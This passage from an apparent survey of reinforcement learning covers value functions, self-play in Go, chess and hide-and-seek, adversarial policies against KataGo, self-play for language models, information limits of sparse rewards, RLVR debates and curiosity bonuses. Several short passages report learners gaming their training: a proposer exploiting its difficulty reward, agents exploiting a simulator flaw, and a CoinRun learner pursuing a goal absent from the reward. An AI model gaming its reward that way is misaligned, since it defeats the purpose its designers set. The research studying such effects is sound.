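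Byrnes's clearest example is people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. On his account, the brain's reward function would rate the drug as good, but the learned value function rates it as bad and determines what they do. Because they never take the drug, they never get a reward that would change the estimate. Some people who are already addicted go further and in effect edit their own reward by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, or naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids.

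A more ordinary explanation for the refusal is that the value function may rate the drug as bad because it correctly predicts the long-run return. Addiction also brings withdrawal, illness and the loss of friends, and the brain may register all of these as bad. On this explanation, the value function has overridden only the first dose's reward. The example supports Byrnes's stronger claim only if taking the drug would have raised the person's total return, and nobody has measured that.

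CoinRun doesn't have this ambiguity, because reaching the end wall gives no reward once the coin has moved. The learner there had acquired a goal that wasn't in the reward, and it scored worse as a result. A learned critic can misdirect a planning learner in the same way, but even a perfect critic can't raise the highest return that the reward allows.

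## When does self-play keep supplying new things to learn?

A learner on a fixed task has less to learn as it improves, and nothing more to learn once it earns the highest return the reward allows. Self-play postpones that point because the opponent is a copy of the learner and improves with it. The reward function never changes, but a win takes more skill late in training than at the start.

In Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiments, learning slowed once a network was beating a fixed opponent most of the time. On the Elo scale, which rates players of games such as chess and Go, a learner that starts level with a fixed opponent wins half its games at first, about 75% after gaining 200 points, and 99% after gaining 800. If the opponent is a copy that gains the same 800 points, the learner still wins half its games, and a slightly better move still shows up in the results.

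The task changes even though the written reward stays the same, because the opponent's changing replies are part of the learner's environment. As a result, the average reward stays near the middle however much both sides improve, so researchers have to measure progress another way, usually with matches against older versions or outside programs.

### Go, chess and shogi

TD-Gammon had this mechanism and also dice, which the best-known programs after it lacked. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random play, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single neural network that outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

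Before each move, the program runs a tree search along 1,600 lines of play that the network rates as promising, and the network evaluates the position where each line stops. The moves that the search visits most often are usually better than those the network rated highest beforehand. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search visited most, and its prediction of the game's result towards the actual one. The next search uses the improved network, so it finds better moves.

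The search turns the single result of each game into a training target for every move. It adds nothing to the reward, because it uses only the rules of Go and the outputs of a network trained on earlier games.

After three days of training on 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had the same basic design but also used human games and hand-made features. The researchers also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on expert games. As in Tesauro's backgammon experiments, this network predicted expert moves better than the self-taught player but won less often. The self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours of training.

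The program learned Go in a different order than people usually do. Three hours into training, it captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, it had learned the basics of which groups of stones live and which die. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn in their first lessons, only much later.

AlphaZero used almost the same method for three games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, added a reward of 0 for a draw and reported these results from matches of 100 games:

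| Game | Training games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that their programmers had refined using a great deal of expert knowledge. AlphaZero had the rules, including a perfect simulator for its search, and a board encoding based on those rules. Its designers also had to add substitutes for some features that backgammon has built in. They added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program would try moves it didn't already favour. They also stopped chess and shogi games that ran too long and scored them as draws.

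The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well.

### Hide-and-seek

Board games leave open whether self-play can produce skills that look useful outside the game. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They put two teams of simulated agents, hiders and seekers, in a play area with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. To give the hiders time to prepare, the seekers couldn't move during the first 40% of each episode, and neither team received this reward. An agent that left the area lost 10 points. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, but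 no reward depended on it.

| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps far away before building | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
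| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes first | Later still |

Each stage made the other team's previous strategy inadequate. Seekers had no use for ramps until the hiders had shelters, and their use of ramps then gave hiders a reason to lock the ramps away. The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Box riding was possible only because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so it was partly the discovery of a flaw in the simulator.

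The progression also depended on batch size and on random variation in the layouts. Training never converged with a quarter of the usual batch size or less. With less variation, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes got no further than carrying boxes as shields.

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything reusable by giving them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared agents pretrained on hide-and-seek with agents that started from scratch and agents pretrained on a reward for novelty. Hide-and-seek pretraining was slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. It was slightly worse than novelty pretraining at keeping count of boxes that had gone out of sight.

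The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Hiders had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes, yet the pretrained agents ended up no better at the task than agents trained from scratch, and learned slightly more slowly. The researchers suspected that the agents' skills were too tied to the original game to transfer. They also reset the network's last layer for the tests, which may have erased some of what the agents had learned. Either way, the videos of agents building forts suggest a more general ability to build than the researchers measured in the tests.

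Baker and colleagues did not expect a seventh stage. Self-play supplies new problems only while agents can still find new counter-strategies in the environment, and their environment had few objects and few ways to use them.

### Going round in circles

An improving opponent is useful only if beating it is progress. AlphaGo Zero replaced its best version whenever a new one won 55% of their games, a lead of about 35 Elo points. A hundred such replacements would add up to about 3,500 points only if a player who beats the current best version would also beat the earlier ones.

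In rock-paper-scissors this is false. Suppose a learner starts by always playing rock, and each new version only has to beat the one before:

| Round | Champion | New version | New version against the original rock player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Wins |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | Loses |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Draws |

In rock-paper-scissors, every version of the learner beats its predecessor in every game, yet after three rounds the learner is back where it began. The only unbeatable strategy is to play each move a third of the time, and a learner that reaches it has nothing further to learn. Against rock, for example, this strategy earns (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0 on average, and the same holds against paper and scissors.

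Suppose the game also has a master strategy that beats the other three. A learner that only has to beat its latest version may still cycle through rock, paper and scissors without ever finding it. But if the learner keeps its old versions as opponents and has to beat both rock and paper, scissors fails because it loses to rock. Only the master strategy beats both, so the learner can no longer succeed by cycling.

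Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) built a general theory on this idea in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They proposed that the games people enjoy are "games of skill", in which strategies form layers. A strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in the layers below, so cycles occur only within a layer. The middle layers are enormous and the top ones small, which gives the shape of a spinning top.

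They proved that the cycles can be extremely long. Two Go players can each signal an identity number of about 1,000 bits through the order in which they place stones on their own half of the board. They then look up the two numbers in an agreed table to decide who resigns. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. A sensible person would not play any of these strategies, but an algorithm that starts from random behaviour has no prior knowledge that rules them out.

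They also prove how many past opponents are enough for a learner. Suppose each new strategy beats every member of a stored population and replaces one of them. The process then reaches the top if the population has at least as many strategies as the highest layer that any of its members occupies. If the whole population is still below the widest layer, it must have at least as many strategies as that layer. In the four-strategy example, the theorem requires three opponents, although two are enough. In a game where every stronger player beats every weaker one, a single opponent is enough, which is plain self-play.

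The learner needs fewer opponents as it improves, because the layers get narrower. This may explain why AlphaZero, with its powerful search, managed with only its latest self as an opponent. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained against a league that included players meant to exploit the others. Nobody can work out the size of the widest layer in a large game without examining the entire game.

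Czarnecki and colleagues tested the theory on small games such as Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, sampling about 1,000 players for each. Small populations kept cycling among strategies, but above a critical size, nearly all populations reached the best strategy. For StarCraft, they could analyse only AlphaStar's league. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that the number of cyclic relations in that league correlated strongly with the players' strength, unlike in the board game Hex. This fits poorly with the theory's prediction that cycles become rarer among the strongest players.

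### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a cycle involving KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. If the theory held for full-sized Go, cycles should matter little among players that strong. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. Their strongest adversary won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo without search, and 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any human.

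The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It wins by drawing KataGo into a blunder that loses a large ring-shaped group of stones. Human players easily learn to see this danger. Human experts have used the same strategy to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

If KataGo is still far from perfect play, cycles at its level are consistent with the spinning top. But then a program can be far better than every human and still be in the part of the top where beating itself guarantees little.

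The reward was sound. KataGo loses the game when it loses a ring, and the loss counts against it in training like any other. But such losses rarely happen when the opponent has the same blind spot and doesn't know how to exploit the mistake.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, came to suspect self-play after testing three defences:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its training games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions of the dangerous kind. The resulting program resisted the original adversary. A newly trained one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even with 65,536 search steps per move.
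- The researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 81% of its games to a fresh one when it used 512 search steps. That adversary had needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power.
- They trained a professional-level Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. It had the same weakness, so the original network design was not the cause.

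Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. The variations look nearly identical to a human, but the defended programs had to learn them more or less one at a time. Tseng and colleagues suggested that playing only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration. They didn't test this directly, but it remains the most likely explanation after ruling out others.

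### Language models that set their own problems

Most tasks people want a language model to do have no winner, so copying AlphaZero's self-play is not straightforward. The usual approach is to train a proposer that makes up problems and a solver that answers them. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes two 2025 systems that do this, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. In each, the proposer and solver start from the same model, and people supply no problems. A later system, Agent0, does the same for tasks that require tools.

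In the coding version, the proposer writes a short Python function and an input, and the solver predicts what the function will print. The Python interpreter then runs the function to check the prediction, just as the rules of Go determine who won each of AlphaGo Zero's games.

The proposer has to set problems just within the solver's reach, a job with no equivalent in Go, where an opponent only has to play well to provide a suitable challenge. A proposer that only tried to defeat the solver could set problems that nobody can answer, which would teach the solver nothing. The designer therefore has to write a second reward for setting problems of the right difficulty, and the proposer can exploit it. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to this kind of exploitation.

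Training can also collapse. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that, on the coding task, the deciding factor was the filter on what enters the training set. Without it, training collapsed irreversibly whatever the reward. When the solver's reward came from the model itself instead of a real check, giving the proposer access to correct answers made the collapse faster. The same collapse occurred in a miniature language with 15 operators and only integer results, so quirks of Python can't explain it.

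When training stays stable, the gains tend to come early. *π-Play* (2026) adds a teacher with privileged information to the two roles. After one round, its models matched or beat what an earlier system, Dr.Zero, had reached after three. But the third round brought only modest gains for two models, and another model's score fell from 250 to 249.7. Further rounds added little or nothing.

Other plateaus are weaker evidence because some methods called "self-play" are closer to imitation. In self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, a model trains against its own previous version until its answers match a fixed set of examples, so those examples limit how much it can improve. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports that a method of this type stopped improving after the third of six rounds. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which applies the approach to spreadsheet formulas, reports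 that gains shrank after three or four rounds. Neither result shows that a contest with a real winner would level off as quickly.

Self-play removes the need for a graded reward when a rule can determine the winner, but people still have to choose the contest. OpenAI's researchers chose hide-and-seek and put the boxes in the room. A proposer makes part of that choice by selecting the solver's next program, but it is limited to Python programs because people picked a kind of problem that an interpreter can check. Two copies of a model could also compete to write the clearer explanation or the kinder letter, but an interpreter couldn't determine the winner.

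## How much can be learned from one score at the end of a task?

In self-play between equal copies, about half the episodes end in a win. Most tasks have no equally matched opponent to keep the success rate near half. A program that has to prove a theorem or repair software may fail thousands of times in a row and receive a terminal reward of 0 each time.

### Finding the first success

The lock with twenty switches is an example of a task that requires n two-way choices and gives a reward of 1 only if all of them are correct. Random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one episode in a thousand for n = 10, one in a million for n = 20, and one in a trillion for n = 40. A million random attempts at the lock have only a 61% chance of including a success, and the learner learns nothing from the reward until it first succeeds.

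The lock is hard because the score is all-or-nothing, not because it comes at the end. If the score still came only at the end but counted the correct switches, the learner could set every switch down, note the score, then flip one switch per episode and see whether the score rises or falls. It would find the combination in at most 21 episodes, compared with a million under the all-or-nothing rule.

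A curriculum, which orders tasks from easy to hard, also works. If someone sets fifteen of the twenty switches correctly in advance, the learner has to guess only five, which takes 32 attempts on average. Once it has learned those, it moves on to the next five. Four such stages take about 128 attempts. However, whoever presets the switches has to know the combination.

Earlier learning helps too. A learner that already sets each switch correctly 90% of the time opens the lock in about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Language models usually start reinforcement learning in roughly this position. A curiosity bonus is another remedy, though on this lock it could do little more than prevent repeated guesses.

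### Bits per episode

Once successes do occur, information theory limits how much each score can convey. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the learner passes with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average at most:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of passing | Bits per episode | Episodes per bit |
|---|---|---|
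| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 0.00002 | 49,000 |

The formula is symmetric, so a learner that passes 99.9% of the time also gets only 0.011 bits per episode. Turning a fairly reliable system into a very reliable one therefore takes many episodes.

TD-Gammon 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games. A win or loss carries at most 1 bit, so wins and losses alone gave the program at most 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes. Distinguishing gammons from plain wins could at most double that.

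Wins and losses alone probably gave Tesauro's 1992 backgammon network plenty of information. It had about 8,000 weights and trained on 200,000 games, so the results supplied up to 25 bits per weight. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, cites an estimate that neural networks can store about 2 bits per weight. That estimate comes from language models, so it is only a rough guide to a backgammon network.

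The bound also covers only the information in the reward, which is much less than what the learner acquires. The rules of backgammon and the goal of winning already determine the best play, so a computer with unlimited power could work it out without any training games. Real learners need the games because their computing power is limited, and the games contain far more information than their results. Each game gave TD-Gammon fifty or more positions and what followed them.

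### Is reinforcement learning too inefficient for language models?

Language models usually learn by policy gradient methods. If an attempt scores above average, these methods make everything the model did in it more likely, and if it scores below average, less likely. Schulman and his colleagues write the update as a product:

G = S × A

S is the change in the weights that would make the attempt more likely, and A, the advantage, is how far its score was above or below average. S depends only on what the model did. The reward function R can affect the update only through A, so given the training so far:

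I(G; R) ≤ H(A)

Here I is the number of bits the update provides about the reward function, and H(A) is the information in the advantage. With a pass-or-fail score, this comes to about one bit per episode, however large the model is. If the model never passes, A is always 0, so H(A) is 0 too. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, so by this estimate its rewards supplied less than a megabyte of information.

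Thinking Machines tested a consequence of the one-bit estimate using LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on instead. At one bit per attempt, 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems should supply at most 320,000 bits, which ought to fit in a very small add-on. The smallest add-on they tried had 3 million weights, and training it worked as well as training the whole 8-billion-weight model. In supervised learning on large datasets, small add-ons did worse than training the whole model. The result fits the estimate, but a small add-on might also be enough because the model already had most of the skill.

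Schulman and his colleagues did not consider the one-bit limit fundamental to reinforcement learning. A learner that also trains itself to predict what it will observe could get much more information from each episode.

The researcher Toby Ord made a more pessimistic comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Ord estimated that each token provides up to 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, a model may write over 10,000 tokens, and perhaps a million on long tasks, before it receives a single pass-or-fail score. He concluded that the information available per hour of training is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

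Ord acknowledged that these are upper limits, that partial credit could raise them, and that some bits are worth more than others, since knowing whether a solution works matters more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. His best guess was that reinforcement learning adds depth in the areas a company trains on but little breadth. DeepMind's Atari programs, for example, became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

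*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, replies that reinforcement learning often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred updates, and sometimes within ten, which pretraining can't do. The post's explanation is that most of the information in pretraining concerns incidental details of text, whereas every bit of the score concerns success at the task.

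The post's best evidence is a comparison with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict its own successful solutions. The model gets a signal on every token, as in pretraining, yet fine-tuning reportedly works less well than reinforcement learning on the final score, so the number of bits can't be the whole explanation. But the post is explicitly speculative and gives no figures for this comparison, and fine-tuning on successes also discards whatever the model could have learned from its failures.

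The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The post accepts that reinforcement learning can make only a small, precise change to a model and could not teach a language from scratch. Programs that learned Atari games entirely through reinforcement learning needed enormous amounts of play.

It is less clear how quickly the returns diminish. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that reinforcement learning takes 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation at answer time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that such estimates rest on limited data.

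### Does training add anything the base model lacked?

If the score conveys so little, training on it might only help a language model draw on abilities it already has. Researchers have argued about this mainly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on whether its final answer passes an automatic check. They compare the trained model with the base model, which is the same model before RLVR.

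The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a 72% chance of falling within 128 attempts. Averages over many problems can therefore reverse as k grows, as in this invented example with two problems:

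| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if it gets one attempt, but it has lost a problem that the base model could solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In all three areas, the trained models solved more problems with few attempts per problem (small k), but the base models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1%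 to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

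Yue and colleagues also made the trained model's answers about as random as the base model's, but the trained model still fell behind at large k. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did better than the base model at every k they tested. A written solution gives the student a signal at every token, including for steps it would rarely have tried.

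This is good evidence about the training methods they tested, but "the base model could already do it" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because even a random backgammon player will produce a perfect game given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues made the same point about random strings of tokens, so they kept to practical numbers of attempts. Making a rare success dependable can also matter a great deal on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a hundred-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time, although it has learned no new kind of step.

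Other researchers report that reinforcement learning gave models new abilities. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks and reported that the model then solved some problems that the base model had failed at every attempt. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones.

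*OMEGA* (2025) found less composition when it trained models on each maths skill in a pair separately, then tested them on problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone but almost always failed to combine them. On problems that required a qualitatively new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

A small experiment shows how much can depend on what a model already knows. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic that replaces numbers with arbitrary symbols, so that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model could not rely on familiar sums. The model was given a list of operations and had to find either the result from the starting number or the starting number from the result. Working forwards suits the first kind of problem, and undoing the operations from the end suits the second.

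The researchers first trained three versions of the model on worked examples with two to five operations. One version saw only forward solutions, another only backward solutions, and the third a random mixture. All three then received the same reward for a correct final answer on problems with six to nine operations.

| Worked examples | Accuracy before reinforcement learning, 2–5 operations | Accuracy after it, 6–9 operations |
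|---|---|---|
| Forward only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backward only | About 80% | About 50% |
| Both | About 80% | At least 95% |

The model that had seen both methods learned which one to use for each kind of problem. The other two got better at the method they knew, but neither invented the missing one, which is why they did worse. All three had the same reward, and a perfect learner would have used both methods under it. The experiment used one small model on an artificial task, so it doesn't show that larger models never find new methods.

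Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw the model carry out longer chains of reasoning after training, but they count this as improvement of an existing strategy, whereas Yuan and colleagues call composition a new skill. They disagree partly about what counts as new, and a strict enough standard would exclude even an expert's backgammon plan, since it is composed of legal moves.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary RLVR tends to stay within the base model's range. Problems just beyond that range would teach the model most, but the model never solves them, so there is no successful solution to reinforce. Judging by the title, the paper's remedy is a curriculum, which makes the task easier at first, like presetting some of the switches on the lock.

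Improvement after RLVR doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that some models improved at mathematics even when the reward had nothing to do with whether the answer was correct. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from habits the model acquired in pretraining. The effect was strong in Qwen models, and much of the evidence in this dispute comes from those models. Schulman and his colleagues used a Llama model for some of their tests because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added.

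Systems trained with reinforcement learning now solve research-level mathematics problems, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did in September 2026 on the benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4. This rules out a low limit on what the whole training process can produce, but it doesn't show how much the reward contributed. Measuring that would require giving the base model many attempts at the same problems.

### Grading every step

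Marking every step of a solution gives more feedback than marking only the final answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment in which Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is correct, on human marks for every step. It improved performance in mathematics by about 8% compared with a verifier trained on final answers alone.

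Step grades are expensive, and in theory a learner can sometimes work them out from final scores. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied a learner with a fixed set of recorded episodes, each with only a total score. Their method looks for a reward for each step such that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. The learner then uses these estimates as if someone had graded every step. For any policy, the error in its predicted return is at most about:

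H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / N)

H is the number of steps, N the number of recorded episodes, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the accepted risk that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often that action in that state appears in the recorded data.

Jia and colleagues concluded that, with good data coverage, learning from final scores is not fundamentally harder than learning from a score at each step, because the error grows only polynomially with the number of steps. You can't tell from one episode's total whether a good first step made up for a bad second one, but the method works because other episodes combine those steps differently, and comparing their totals helps separate the effects of each step.

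The lock shows how much C matters. Suppose the recorded episodes are random and the score counts correct switches. The new policy always sets each switch correctly, and the random episodes do so half the time, so C is 2. If the score is all-or-nothing, the state also has to record whether every switch so far is correct. Only about one in a million random episodes gets every switch right, so C is about a million.

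Language models are closer to the second case. The state is usually the whole text so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never share a state again. Jia and colleagues note that coverage must then hold for entire solutions, which can make C exponentially larger. Their theorem still applies, but its guarantee may be too weak to help with a model that writes thousands of tokens.

The theorem also assumes that someone has already collected the data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that must explore to collect their own. They found an algorithm that learns efficiently from final scores when a version of the coverage condition holds. But they also constructed a two-step problem whose reward depends on d unknown numbers. The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with d if the learner sees only the total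 reward, but roughly as d² if it sees the reward at each step.

A program can also grade steps without human markers. It stops a solution partway, completes it many times from that point, and counts how often the answer is correct. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding each step for the change it makes in expected success leaves the best policy the same. Rewarding the expected success itself can lead to a worse policy, much as Dabney and Barto's learner went wrong when they used values as rewards. The method needs no information beyond the final check, but it takes many extra attempts. If no completion succeeds, every step gets a grade of 0.

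## What does rewarding curiosity add?

A learner that never succeeds at its task may still make progress if it also earns a reward for something easier to find, such as a room it has never entered.

Psychologists call a motivation intrinsic when a person does something for its own sake. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two students with the same mathematics homework, one of whom does it out of interest and the other for the grade. In machine learning, an intrinsic reward is one that the learner computes from its own knowledge or skill. The learner usually trains on a weighted sum:

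r = r(task) + β × r(intrinsic)

The weight β sets how much the intrinsic reward, or bonus, counts. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan divided intrinsic rewards into two families, which *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarizes. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how well the learner can predict its surroundings, and competence-based rewards depend on what it can do.

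### Counting and predicting

The simplest bonus is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the learner has visited state s. It uses a square root because uncertainty about an average shrinks at that rate. But in a video game almost every screen differs from all earlier ones in some detail, so N(s) is nearly always 0.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model that gives each screen a probability ρ, based on the screens so far. If ρ′ is the probability that the model would give the same screen after seeing it once more, the pseudo-count is:

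N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose a screen has appeared once in nine frames and the model only tracks frequencies. Then ρ is 1/9, ρ′ is 2/10, and N̂ is exactly 1. A model that generalizes also gives a partial count to a new screen that resembles old ones. The bonus in the experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and 0.005 after 100 visits.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded surprise instead. A network predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its error becomes the reward:

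r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ(s) is a list of features of the state, φ̂ is the prediction, and η sets the scale. A learner rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels could collect rewards forever by watching leaves move in the wind. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the features by having a network infer the learner's action from two successive states. Leaves don't help with that, so training doesn't push the network to represent them.

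One test used a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the learner started 270 steps away, it never solved the maze without curiosity and always solved it with curiosity, even with white noise over 40% of its view. From 350 steps away, the curious learner succeeded in 66% of runs, a rough figure because there were only three runs per setting.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a cheaper measure of novelty, known as RND. They gave one network, f, random weights and never trained it. They trained a second network, f̂, to reproduce the first one's output on the states the learner visited, and used the error as the reward:

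r = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

f̂ learns to predict f's arbitrary output accurately on familiar kinds of screens but not on unfamiliar ones, so its error indicates how new a screen is. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out two drawbacks: the method needs a suitable random network to begin with, and the reward disappears over time as f̂ learns to generalize.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test for these bonuses is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and even a perfect player may go hundreds of steps between rewards. A random player picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Before 2016, most published learners had average scores close to zero.

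With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' learner regularly got through 15 rooms, and one run reached 6,600 points. Two years later, RND averaged 8,152 points after training on 1.97 billion frames. Without the bonus, the same learner averaged 2,497, and the average human scores 4,753. RND learners that never received the game's score still found more than half the rooms, and one found 21.

RND did less well when exploring required giving up immediate points. The level has four keys and six doors, each door uses up a key, and the last room is behind two doors. To reach it, the learner has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would earn points. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and the learner rarely stumbled on the strategy.

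The bonus also led to odd behaviour. Once a learner had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggested that such dangerous situations are hard to reach, so they remain rare in the learner's experience and keep earning a bonus.

### The noisy television

A learner rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next image and so keeps earning rewards for watching.

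Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built this situation in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the learner an action that changed the channel at random. Pathak's features are meant to ignore whatever the learner can't affect, but the learner could affect this television. It drastically slowed learning, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently.

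The same thing can happen without a television. Atari researchers often make the game repeat the player's last action at random, so that a program can't just memorize a sequence of moves. In the RND experiments, a learner rewarded for failing to predict the next screen went back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, because the random repeats kept it from predicting whether its next step would take it through the door. It averaged 400 points. RND avoids this problem because f always gives the same output for the same screen, so f̂ has nothing random to predict.

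A more general solution, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward learning progress, the amount by which the error falls:

r = eₙ(A) − eₙ₊₁(A)

The two terms are the learner's error on event A before and after it learns from a new observation. In this invented example, a learner chooses between three things to watch:

| | Error before | Error after | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
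|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| New puzzle | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Noisy television | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

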